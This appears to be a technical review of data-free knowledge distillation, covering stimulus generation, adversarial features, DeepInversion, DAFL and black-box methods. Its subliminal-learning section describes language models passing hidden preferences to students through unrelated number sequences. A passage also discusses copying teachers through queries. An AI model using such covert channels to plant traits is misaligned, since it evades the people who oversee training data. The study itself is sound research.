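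The stimuli's distance from real data lowers accuracy even for a student with the teacher's architecture. But every student in an experiment trains on the same stimuli and takes the same test, so the distance alone can't explain why the students differ. How much accuracy a student loses also depends on its inductive bias. More realistic inputs should therefore make the student's design less important. This happened on digits, where removing two layers reduced accuracy much less with GAN images than with stimuli.

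### Different paths through the network

Stimuli differ from real data inside the network as well as in their pixels. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared the two in Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They made feature visualisations for its output neurons and recorded the activations these caused in every layer. For each layer they then calculated the rank correlation between the activations for a visualisation and for photographs of the same class. To interpret the result, they placed it on a scale set by real photographs:

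$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{vis}}$ is the correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ the correlation between two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{different}}$ the correlation between photographs of different classes. A visualisation scores 1 if the network processes it like a photograph of its class. The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third.

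This makes it surprising that anyone can train a classifier on such images. If stimuli and real images take different paths through the teacher, a student could learn the stimuli's path perfectly and still learn nothing useful for real images.

Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that detects with 99.5% accuracy whether the input is a photograph or a visualisation. The output neurons respond to photographs as before, but each responds to visualisations like the neuron for another class. The network's accuracy on photographs hardly changed (69.1% before and 68.7% after), but the visualisation for every class now showed a different class. A student trained on stimuli from this network would presumably learn the wrong label for every class. The teacher's accuracy on real data therefore can't guarantee useful stimuli, and the Oslo method relies on ordinary training not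 producing a network that treats photographs and visualisations so differently.

They support this with a theorem. Suppose we know which inputs give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. If we guess the midpoint for any other input, we are wrong by at most $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a smaller error, even if the function is known to be a neural network trained in the usual way. Reliable prediction requires knowing much more about the function, for instance that it is constant.

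The Oslo results don't contradict the theorem. Their students are trained on thousands of labelled stimuli per class instead of two extremes, and the theorem concerns the worst case, which ordinary training may never produce. But the theorem does support the idea that the stimuli leave much undetermined and the student's bias has to determine the rest.

The layer comparison is also less damaging than it looks. A score of 0 means that a visualisation is as similar to a cat photograph as a photograph of another class is, and photographs of different classes have a lot in common, such as edges and corners. A student can learn an edge filter from stimuli and use it on digits even if the score for that layer is 0. Nikolaidis and colleagues compared how a convolutional student trained on digit stimuli responded to a real 2 and to a stimulus for 2. In the first layer, most of the responses to the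 stimulus seemed to pick out parts that resemble a proper 2. The second layer was harder to interpret, and some of its responses to the stimulus seemed to contain no recognisable pattern. The comparison by Geirhos and colleagues would give a firmer answer than this one pair of images judged by eye, and it would be easy to run on the Oslo teacher and each student.

### Patterns that people can't see

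Unrecognisable images may still contain patterns that predict the class in real data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this idea with adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network err. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted small change $\delta$ to each image:

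$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the class, including non-robust ones.

For the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took the training photographs of CIFAR-10 and chose a new class $t$ for each one. They then changed its pixels slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class:

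$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x', t)$$

Here $L$ is the network's loss and $\varepsilon$ is a small limit on the change. They labelled the altered photograph $t$, so to a person the training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked as cats. This resembles the Oslo procedure, which also changes an input until a trained network assigns it to a chosen class. The main difference is that here each image starts as a photograph and must stay close to it.

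Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

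In the last row, the fixed rule gives all photographs of one class the same wrong label, for instance labelling every dog as a cat. A network that relied on what people see would learn to call dogs cats and fail on the real test. A network could classify dogs correctly only by using the tiny changes, so these must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of dogs.

Experiments with the same kind of images suggest why architecture matters. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make a set with the fixed rule and trained five architectures on it. When trained on ordinary photographs instead, the architectures that had learned most from this set were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, probably because they pick up the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50. Similarly, the classifiers that recognised the fewest stimuli in the Oslo recognition test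 made the worst students. Each comparison covers only a handful of classifiers, and neither proves the cause. But they suggest a measurable version of the inductive-bias explanation, in which a student learns from stimuli to the extent that it would use the same patterns when trained on real data.

Published replies to the experiment limit what it shows. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the changes might shift visible features slightly towards the new class, and found that a network could get a little accuracy from this leakage when the new classes are random. Under the fixed rule, the visible features point to the wrong class, so the 43.7% is the safer evidence. In another reply, Goh noted that a feature could meet the definition of useful and non-robust just by combining a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that if the features were of this kind,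 networks trained on their altered images could not have classified real photographs.

In a reply more relevant to stimuli, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network could not learn a good classifier from them. So an image can strongly affect a network without containing anything that predicts the class in real data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful non-robust features exist, not that every adversarial example depends on them. Both predictive patterns and the teacher's quirks can raise its confidence, and the Oslo loss doesn't distinguish between them, so stimuli probably contain both.

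Whether a non-robust feature is useful may also depend on how the network learned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that such features were useful across networks trained in the same way, but not across networks trained in different ways, such as learning from labels and learning to fill in hidden parts of an image. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between networks trained differently. The Oslo students all learned from labels, but a random forest learns from them very differently than a neural network does, so it could well rely on other patterns.

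A slightly robust teacher, trained to resist very small changes to its input, might produce patterns that transfer better to students unlike it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that adversarial examples from slightly robust networks transfer better to other architectures, and that the improvement is dramatic when the examples target a particular wrong class. Stimuli also target a particular class. If the result carries over, a hospital could train its teacher this way to improve those students' scores. This may lower the teacher's own accuracy somewhat, and neither Oslo paper tested it.

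### Responses that belong to one network

Feather and colleagues' metamers provide independent evidence that some of a network's responses are specific to that network. A metamer matches the activations that a real image caused, so nothing in the matched layer is extreme, yet other networks and people often fail to recognise it. Geirhos and colleagues report that visualisations usually cause much larger activations than photographs, but this is probably not the only reason other classifiers find them hard to recognise. Model-specific responses also exist at ordinary levels of activation, so lowering the acceptance threshold is unlikely to remove them.

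These responses differ even between networks with the same architecture. The Oslo teacher and a second network with its architecture disagreed on a fifth of the stimuli. A student with that architecture still did almost as well when trained on stimuli as when trained on real digits. Apparently, either it learned enough from the shared patterns, or the quirks differed between stimuli and partly cancelled out. A student of another type shares fewer of the patterns with the teacher, so more of the training set is noise. Feather and colleagues' results support the existence of model-specific responses but can't show how much these harm a student, because the study tested recognition and did not train students on metamers.

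### Shared starting weights

In some experiments, a student learns from its teacher only if both started from the same random weights. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a language model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a copy of the model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. In their simpler version on MNIST, a student that never saw a digit or a class output classified more than half of the test digits correctly.

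In the MNIST version, the network has ten class outputs and some auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning, all computed from the same hidden layer. The teacher trains on real digits using only the class outputs, but its auxiliary outputs also change because training changes the hidden layer. The student starts from the teacher's original random weights and learns to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of pure noise. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated this with a small dense network in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The student reached 75.16% accuracy on real digits when it shared the teacher's starting weights, but only 9.52%, no better than guessing, when it didn't.

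Li and colleagues explain the effect by following one training step of each network. Let $x_o$ be a digit and $x_u$ a noise image, and suppose the teacher takes one gradient step on the digit. If the student then takes one step to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on the noise image, its class scores for the digit change by approximately

$$\Delta z(x_o) \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^{\top} \nabla_z \ell_T(x_o), \qquad M = W_z\, J(x_o)\, J(x_u)^{\top} W_h^{\top}$$

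The step sizes are $\eta$ and $\eta_T$, and $\nabla_z \ell_T$ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the class scores. The weights $W_z$ lead from the hidden layer to the class outputs, and the weights $W_h$ lead from it to the auxiliary outputs. $J(x)$ gives the effect of each earlier weight on the hidden layer for the input $x$. The product $J(x_o)J(x_u)^{\top}$ is therefore large when the weights that matter for the noise image also matter for the digit.

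The important part is $M M^{\top}$. For any vector $v$,

$$v^{\top} M M^{\top} v = \lVert M^{\top} v \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so to this approximation the student's scores can't move against the direction that lowers the teacher's loss. One factor $M$ comes from the student's step and the other from the teacher's, and they match only because both networks start with the same weights. With different starting weights the two factors are unrelated, and the product can push the scores either way. Real training takes many steps, during which the factors drift apart and other digits interfere. Li and colleagues argue that these disturbances average out. In their experiment the student's steps were noisy but consistently moved in the right direction, and with different starting weights they showed almost no such tendency.

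Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found further support in language models. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer of an animal preference became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the preference were transferred through the meaning of the numbers, noise should have weakened the effect. They conclude that transfer depends largely on arbitrary connections in the weights, which a student can use only if it has the same ones.

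However, shared starting weights are not strictly necessary in language models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many teachers to favour an animal, then trained students on the teachers' number sequences. They counted how many students had a stronger preference than every control student after training. The table gives the results for the Pythia models and, in the last row, for pairs of a Pythia and an OLMo model.

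| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

In OLMo models, sharing starting weights mattered less than sharing training text. The median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 2.1 points when teacher and student shared only their starting weights, and 3.4 points when they shared only their training text. Tang and colleagues also found that transfer between two models can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't alone determine how much a student learns.

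In other tests, transfer between different models was also weak or absent. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on these sequences named the cat as its favourite animal in 57 to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls*. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the preference to one direction in the model's activations. Shifting a model's activations along that direction helped it predict numbers written by the same model with the same preference, but it helped much less, or made the predictions worse, when another model had written the numbers.

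Shared starting weights can't explain the Oslo students' success. In the 2019 experiment with stimuli pushed away from real digits, the student started from different weights than the teacher and still did well. The half-size student could not have shared the teacher's starting weights, because its layers are smaller, but it scored almost as well as the identical student.

Oslo students can learn about digits from a stimulus whatever weights they start from, because they train on class outputs, and the class output for 5 means the same in every network. An auxiliary output has no meaning apart from the weights that produce it, so the fifth auxiliary output of one network is unrelated to the fifth of another. The Oslo student also learned very little from noise and a great deal from stimuli, whereas the student in Li and colleagues' experiment learned more from noise than from real digits.

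Shared starting weights might still improve a student that already resembles its teacher. Stanton and colleagues saw no such benefit in ordinary distillation, but their students trained on photographs. The teacher's starting weights are random and set before it trains on any patient data, so a hospital could publish them with the stimuli. Users with the same architecture could then test whether starting from them helps.

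### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To separate these causes, one could train teachers and students on digits in every combination of teacher type, student type, labels and starting weights. Teachers and students would each be convolutional or dense, with the two types about equally accurate on real digits. Labels would be hard, soft or auxiliary outputs. The student's starting weights would be the same as the teacher's or different, but they can be the same only when the two architectures are identical, which leaves 18 combinations. Generating 60,000 stimuli from each of five teachers per type would take about 20 hours at the speed the Oslo group reported.

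Let $g_{CD}$ be the gap for a convolutional teacher and a dense student, and name the other gaps in the same way, with the teacher first. The effect of resemblance is then

$$I = (g_{CD} + g_{DC}) - (g_{CC} + g_{DD})$$

The longer Oslo study provides two of these four numbers for soft labels, 17.24 points for $g_{CD}$ and 0.56 for $g_{CC}$. If convolutional students just handle strange images better, their advantage of 16.68 points should be the same with a dense teacher, and $I$ would be 0. If only resemblance matters, the two missing gaps should be the same sizes as the known ones, but with the smaller gap for the dense student, and $I$ would be about 33 points.

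| Main cause | What the experiment should show |
|---|---|
| Inductive bias | Each student does best with a teacher of its own type, so $I$ is large |
| Distance from real data | Some types of student do badly with either teacher, and all improve on more realistic inputs |
| Shared predictive patterns | Students do best when their type is easily fooled by the teacher's adversarial examples |
| Shared starting weights | Identical students do much better with the teacher's starting weights, even on class outputs |

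Changing the type of label provides a further check. Less depends on the student's bias with soft labels, so $I$ should be smaller than with hard labels. With auxiliary outputs as labels, only students that share the teacher's starting weights should learn anything. If other students learned too, they would be getting information about the classes from something else in the set-up.

Some students should also train on real digits that the teacher has labelled, to remove the distance from real data. If a dense student learned well from these digits but badly from stimuli, that would show that the inputs cause the poor learning. Random forests and support vector machines can also be students of both kinds of teacher, in versions that predict probabilities so that they can use soft labels.

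The deconvolutional layers of the Oslo generator favour local patterns whatever the teacher. This could help convolutional students even when the teacher is dense, making resemblance look less important than it is. Changing the pixels directly, without a generator, would avoid this problem. The settings also need separate tuning for each pair of teacher and student, with the same number of attempts for each pair.

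## How data-free distillation differs and what it gains

The Oslo loss has a single term, which falls as the teacher becomes more confident in the chosen class. Data-free distillation usually keeps that term and adds others that make the inputs more like real data or find inputs the student has not yet learned. The added terms help little on digits, but on colour photographs a student can fail to learn anything without them.

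### One loss, term by term

In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin and colleagues added the terms one at a time and trained students at every stage. Their program starts from a batch of random noise images and changes the pixels directly, without a generator. In its fullest form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{x}, y) + \alpha_{tv} R_{TV}(\hat{x}) + \alpha_{\ell_2} R_{\ell_2}(\hat{x}) + \alpha_f R_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x}) + \alpha_c R_{\text{compete}}(\hat{x})$$

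Here $\hat{x}$ is the batch of images, $y$ the intended classes, and each $\alpha$ weights a term. $\mathcal{L}$ is the same cross-entropy that the Oslo generator minimises.

$R_{TV}$ grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and $R_{\ell_2}$ with the size of the pixel values, so minimising both makes the images smoother. Yin and colleagues call these two terms and the class term together DeepDream, after a program known for its hallucinatory pictures. The original program activated all the neurons in a layer at once, according to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, whereas the version that Yin and colleagues used as a baseline targets one class and starts from noise.

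$R_{\text{feature}}$ is the term that defines DeepInversion. It relies on batch normalisation, a kind of layer found in most modern convolutional networks. During training, such a layer computes the average and variance of each channel (the output of one filter) over the current batch of images and uses them to rescale that channel. It also keeps running averages of both figures, because after training the network may have to classify a single image, which has no batch to average over. The finished network therefore contains a rough statistical summary of its training data at many layers, and anyone who has the weights can read it. DeepInversion compares these stored figures with the ones that the artificial images produce:

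$$R_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x}) = \sum_l \big\lVert \mu_l(\hat{x}) - \mu_l^{BN} \big\rVert_2 + \sum_l \big\lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - \sigma_l^{2,BN} \big\rVert_2$$

The sums run over the layers. Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the averages and variances for the current batch, and the superscript BN marks the stored ones. Suppose one filter responds to vertical edges and its output averages 0.2 on real photographs. Noise is full of edges, so the average for a batch of noise might be 0.7. To lower the term, the program has to change the pixels until the batch contains about as many edges as real photographs do. In 2019 the Oslo group did nearly the reverse by pushing stimuli away from the activations of real digits.

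The constraint is fairly loose. It applies to a whole batch, 256 images in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so one odd image can pass if the others compensate. Averages and variances also don't record which channels respond together, so many unnatural batches would match them.

$R_{\text{compete}}$ turns the method into Adaptive DeepInversion. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

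$$\text{KL}(p, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

With $p_T$ and $p_S$ for the outputs of teacher and student and $M$ for their average, the term is

$$R_{\text{compete}}(\hat{x}) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{KL}(p_T, M) + \text{KL}(p_S, M)\big)$$

The divergences are 0 when the teacher and student agree, and the loss falls as they disagree more. Together with the class term, which still applies, this produces images that the teacher classifies as intended and the student gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, the program made a new batch of these images after every 50 student training steps and added it to the set.

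### What each term contributed on CIFAR-10

The table gives the students' percentage accuracy on real photographs. Each column is a pair of convolutional networks, with the teacher first, and each row adds a term to the row above it.

| Loss for the images | VGG-11 → VGG-11 | VGG-11 → ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class term only | 13.55 | 13.45 | 13.61 |
| With smoothness (DeepDream) | 36.59 | 39.67 | 29.98 |
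| With stored statistics (DeepInversion) | 84.16 | 83.82 | 91.43 |
| With disagreement (Adaptive DeepInversion) | 90.78 | 90.36 | 93.26 |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 92.34 | 92.34 | 95.42 |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the students learned almost nothing from the class term alone. Using the stored statistics helped by far the most, raising accuracy by 44 to 61 points. Disagreement added fewer points, but it removed about two fifths of the VGG-11 student's remaining errors.

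Changing the student from VGG-11 to ResNet-18 changed accuracy by less than half a point in every row except DeepDream. Changing the teacher had a larger effect. The ResNet-18 student reached 83.82% with DeepInversion images from VGG-11 and 91.43% with images from ResNet-34. The ResNet-34 teacher is three points more accurate than the VGG-11 and has several times as many batch-normalisation layers, which probably tie the images more closely to the real data.

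Real data influenced the settings, as in the Oslo pre-study, because Yin and colleagues chose the weights of the terms by how well the students performed. This influence can't explain gains of forty points.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues made 140,000 images from a ResNet-50 with 77.26% accuracy and trained a new ResNet-50 on them from scratch. It reached 73.8%. That took 250 passes through the images and mixup, a technique that trains a network on blends of two images. After 90 passes without mixup the student reached 68.0%, and for this shorter schedule they also tried other sources of images, all labelled by the teacher:

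| Images | Number | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 215,000 | 76.1% |
| Photographs from MS COCO, another collection | 127,000 | 72.3% |
| DeepInversion | 140,000 | 68.0% |
| BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet | 215,000 | 64.0% |

DeepInversion beat a generator trained on the real data, as the Oslo stimuli did on digits. But ordinary photographs from other sources beat DeepInversion by four points, and they don't have to be generated. Anyone replacing a private dataset should first check whether a similar public one exists. The Oslo group's hospital partners could, for instance, use the A3 teacher to label the public Apnea-ECG recordings, though these total only a few thousand minutes.

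### A generator that is never restarted

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, came closer to the Oslo set-up. Their method, DAFL, appeared a month after the first Oslo paper and also trains a generator against a fixed teacher. The difference is that a single generator serves all classes and supplies new images for as long as the student trains. Its loss has three terms:

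$$L = L_{oh} + \alpha L_a + \beta L_{ie}$$

$L_{oh}$ is the cross-entropy between the teacher's output and the class the teacher scores highest, so it is low when the teacher is confident in any class, rather than in a chosen one. $L_a$ rewards strong activations in the layer before the output, on the assumption that real images activate the teacher's filters more than noise does. $L_{ie}$ is lowest when all classes are equally frequent in the batch.

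Chen and colleagues tested the terms on MNIST with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, as the teacher and a version with half the channels as the student.

| Terms in the generator's loss | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 88.01% |
| Confidence | 78.77% |
| Strong activations | 15.95% |
| Class balance | 88.14% |
| Confidence and strong activations | 42.07% |
| Strong activations and class balance | 95.53% |
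| Confidence and class balance | 97.25% |
| All three | 98.20% |

Without the balance term, training the generator made the student worse, because the images came mostly from a few classes. The Oslo loop avoids this by drawing the class at random before each run, so the most comparable setup is the one with the confidence and balance terms, which reached 97.25%. Adding the activation term removed about a third of the remaining errors. *Generative Adversarial Simulator* (2020), which used the same pair of networks, found no benefit from such a term. However, it restarted its generator every 4,000 student training steps on MNIST, which suggests that a single generator may not supply enough variety.

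### DAFL and the Oslo students on digits

DAFL's MNIST scores come closest to a direct comparison with the Oslo method. A student with the teacher's architecture reached 98.47% against the teacher's 98.91%, a gap of 0.44 points. The gap for the identical student in the longer Oslo study was 0.56 points. Both used soft labels. But DAFL's teacher, LeNet-5, has about 62,000 weights and the Oslo teacher about 1.4 million, and the DAFL student trained on a stream of new images rather than a fixed set of 60,000. Given these differences, the tenth of a point between the two gaps can't be used to judge the effect of the extra terms.

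DAFL looks better for smaller students. The half-size LeNet-5 came within 0.45 points of its score on real digits, while the Oslo student with much narrower layers fell 1.28 points short. The two reductions in size may not be equally severe.

Later methods had little room to improve. *Conditional Generative Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) compares four methods by the share of the teacher's accuracy that the student keeps, which ranges from 99.28% for DAFL to 99.65% for the paper's own method. The identical Oslo student is within that range, keeping 99.56% of its teacher's accuracy (98.64% against 99.08%).

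Chen and colleagues also ran DAFL with dense networks. A teacher with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons taught a student with two layers of 800, which reached 97.91%, compared with 98.11% when it trained on real digits. Dense networks can therefore learn digits from artificial images almost as well as from real ones. In the longer Oslo study, a dense student of a convolutional teacher lost 17 points. The Oslo experiments did not pair a dense student with a dense teacher, and the DAFL result is close to that missing comparison. It fits the view that resemblance to the teacher matters, but DAFL's images may simply suit dense students better.

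On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-34 teacher, a ResNet-18 student trained with DAFL reached 92.22% accuracy. Yin and colleagues found DAFL's images unrecognisable, much like fooling images. Yet this student did slightly better than the one trained on the far more realistic DeepInversion images (91.43%), and only the adaptive version of DeepInversion beat it. So a student can learn to classify photographs without training images that look right to a person, which supports the Oslo group's basic idea.

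### Searching for disagreement alone

Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, dropped the class term altogether. Their generator looks only for images on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and the student then learns to agree:

$$\max_{\theta_G} \; \text{KL}\big(p_T(x), p_S(x)\big) \qquad \min_{\theta_S} \; \text{KL}\big(p_T(x), p_S(x)\big), \qquad x = G(\theta_G, z)$$

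Training alternates one generator step with ten student steps. Once the student matches the teacher in one region of the input space, inputs from that region no longer improve the generator's objective, so it shifts to other regions. The method therefore needs no restarts and no separate loss term for variety. Micaelli and Storkey tried adding such terms and found they didn't help.

With wide residual networks (a convolutional design) on CIFAR-10, the teacher had 94.73% accuracy, and a smaller student reached 89.71% without real data and 93.97% with it. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cut from street photographs, a still smaller student reached 94.06%, compared with 95.88% for distillation on all the real images. About two points of the CIFAR-10 student's accuracy came from an additional loss term that aligns the student's internal activations with the teacher's. This term requires the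 two networks to have a similar block structure.

In a small two-dimensional demonstration, the artificial points mostly travelled along the boundaries between classes, where a half-trained student is most likely to be wrong. The Oslo procedure does almost the opposite, because its acceptance threshold keeps only inputs well inside a class. The Oslo group argued that a student has little to learn where the teacher is undecided, but the student has to get the boundary in the right place, and confident examples alone don't determine where it lies. The teacher's top probability on Micaelli and Storkey's images averaged about 0.8, so the Oslo threshold for digits would reject many of them. Lower or more varied thresholds may therefore be worth retrying on tasks harder than MNIST.

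Micaelli and Storkey were also unusually strict about limiting their use of real data. They chose their settings once, on one pair of networks for CIFAR-10, and kept them for every other experiment. Halving or doubling most of these settings made no difference to the student.

### Is the Oslo method distillation?

When Nikolaidis and colleagues denied in 2019 that their method was distillation, they pointed to the student's independent training. Yet their best results came from soft labels, and training on such labels with cross-entropy is distillation in the strict sense, because

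$$-\sum_c p_T^{(c)} \log p_S^{(c)} = \text{KL}(p_T, p_S) + H(p_T)$$

The entropy $H(p_T)$ depends only on the teacher, so it doesn't affect the student's gradient. The student's updates are therefore the same as if it were minimising its divergence from the teacher, the standard distillation loss at a temperature of 1.

The group has a point about independence, but it concerns access to the teacher, not what the student learns. Once a set of stimuli exists, a user can train on it without access to the teacher, using any learning algorithm. A DAFL student needs the teacher to label new images throughout its training. Micaelli and Storkey's method also needs the teacher's gradients, and it makes images for one particular student. With either method, the Oslo project would have to hand over the hospital's classifier or train every user's student in the hospital.

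DeepInversion without the disagreement term avoids the problem, because it produces a fixed set of images that the owner can release like a set of stimuli. The owner could also include the disagreement term by training a stand-in student, but it is an open question whether images that were hard for the stand-in would also help other students.

### The class term can work on photographs

Yin and colleagues' score of 13.55% for the class term alone may not carry over to the Oslo method, even though that method uses only a class term. Neither Oslo paper trains a student on CIFAR-10, and the two procedures differ in more than the loss. Yin and colleagues began with independent random pixels and changed them one by one. The Oslo generator for digits begins with an almost even grey and builds the image from patches, which already makes the image smoother. It also restarts for nearly every stimulus.

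*ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Its method raises the logarithm of the teacher's probability for a chosen class until the probability passes 0.999, then stores the image with the teacher's output. This is the Oslo objective, with no generator and no penalty for unnatural images. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 student reached 87.97% accuracy with 40,000 images and 91.32% with 200,000. Yin and colleagues had reported 13.61% with the same types of network.

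The method also manages without the teacher's weights. A user who can only send in images and read off the probabilities can't backpropagate, so the program estimates the gradient by trying out small random changes $u_k$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q\,\sigma} \sum_{k} \Delta_k \, u_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is how much the logarithm of the class probability rises or falls when the program adds $\sigma u_k$ to the image. The constant $\sigma$ sets the size of these changes to the image, and $q$ is the number of changes, 8 in these experiments. The image moves in the direction of changes that raise the probability and away from those that lower it.

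Three details probably account for much of the difference from Yin and colleagues' baseline. The images start as smooth colour gradients instead of static. The random changes are drawn on a coarse grid of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 cells and then enlarged, so each step adds broad patches and no pixel noise. While the student trains, the program randomly alters every image, for example by cropping, rotating or blurring it, and the teacher gives each altered copy a new label, so 200 passes yield 200 labelled examples per image. Mukherjee and colleagues don't test these details separately, so their relative importance is unknown. A hospital could easily copy the last one by releasing several altered versions of each stimulus, each with the teacher's label.

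Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.999 increased the student's accuracy from 82.45% to about 88%, but the program needed more than twice as many queries.

The method works better on some datasets than others. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the student reached 80.06%, against 90.44% with real data. On MNIST it reached 97.40%, against 99.04%. All these scores come from the training pass that did best on the real test set, a common practice in this field that makes them slightly too high. A digit took about 14,000 queries on average and a CIFAR-10 image for the ResNet about 900, so a teacher would be expensive to copy if its owner charged for each query.

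### When the teacher reveals only its top class

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, worked with even less. Their teacher returns a hard label and nothing else. Their method, DIP-KD, makes its images without consulting the teacher, by adding up random images of different coarseness:

$$x = \sum_{d} \bar{\alpha}_d \, \text{upscale}(x_d)$$

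Each $x_d$ is a grid of $2^d$ by $2^d$ random cells, enlarged to full size, and the $\bar{\alpha}_d$ are random weights that sum to 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, the grids range from a single cell to 32 by 32. The program then rotates and warps the results and pastes irregular pieces of them together. The teacher labels these images, and a preliminary student learns from the labels. Vo and colleagues use this preliminary student to make the images less alike and to give the final student soft labels, which the teacher does not provide.

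On CIFAR-10, a student trained on ordinary random pixels scored 13.99%. Mixing several scales of noise added 59 points, and warping and pasting added another 5. The two steps that use the preliminary student raised the score to 83.41%, compared with 95.21% for the teacher. So a student can learn much about photographs from images not optimised for any class, as long as the images contain large shapes as well as fine grain. This result and ZOPGA-KD's smooth starting images suggest that Yin and colleagues' simplest students failed mainly because of the static in their images.

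In the same paper, a LeNet-5 student trained on 20,000 images of random pixels with only hard labels reached 96.54% on real MNIST digits. The Oslo students of 2019 scored about 95.5% with 60,000 stimuli and hard labels. Chen and colleagues got 88.01% from random inputs, and Micaelli and Storkey about 90%. The Oslo group's noise control reached only 20%, but it used 1,000 images. Stimuli may therefore be much better than noise when the set is small and no better when it is large. A high score on MNIST is also weak evidence that a set of inputs carries much information. Noise is unreliable, though, and in Vo and colleagues' experiments it gave 42% on USPS, another collection of digits, and 55% on Fashion-MNIST.

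DIP-KD's results on medical images also vary widely. The student was about 1.5 points behind its teacher on breast ultrasound (77.95% against 79.49%) but 24 points behind on blood cells (73.98% against 98.19%). On small photographs in 200 classes, the student reached 28% and the teacher 66%.

### Teachers that resist copying

Some owners want a teacher that nobody can copy. Returning only the top class is a mild defence, as DIP-KD shows. A stronger one is to train a "non-transferable" teacher, which is accurate on its own kind of data and wrong on everything else. Such a teacher gives misleading labels to artificial inputs that differ from the original data, and a loss that rewards only confidence does nothing to keep the inputs close to that data. The Inception network altered by Geirhos and colleagues, in which every visualisation showed the wrong class, is an extreme example of how such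 a teacher could mislead a student.

Matching the stored statistics should offer some protection, because it keeps the images closer to the training data. But an owner can merge these statistics into the neighbouring weights before releasing the network, which leaves nothing to match. None of this threatens the Oslo project, because the hospital makes the stimuli from its own teacher and wants them to work.

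### Results in 2026

*Close Shortcut Wins Long* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, CSWL, with earlier ones, and the table shows part of that comparison. The teacher is a ResNet-34 and the student is a ResNet-18, except on ImageNet, where both are ResNet-50s. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
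| Teacher | 95.70 | 77.94 | 66.44 | 75.45 |
| Student trained on real data | 95.20 | 77.10 | 64.87 | 75.45 |
| DeepInversion | 93.26 | 61.32 | – | 68.00 |
| NAYER | 95.21 | 77.54 | 64.17 | 68.92 |
| CSWL | 95.52 | 77.70 | 64.43 | 69.34 |

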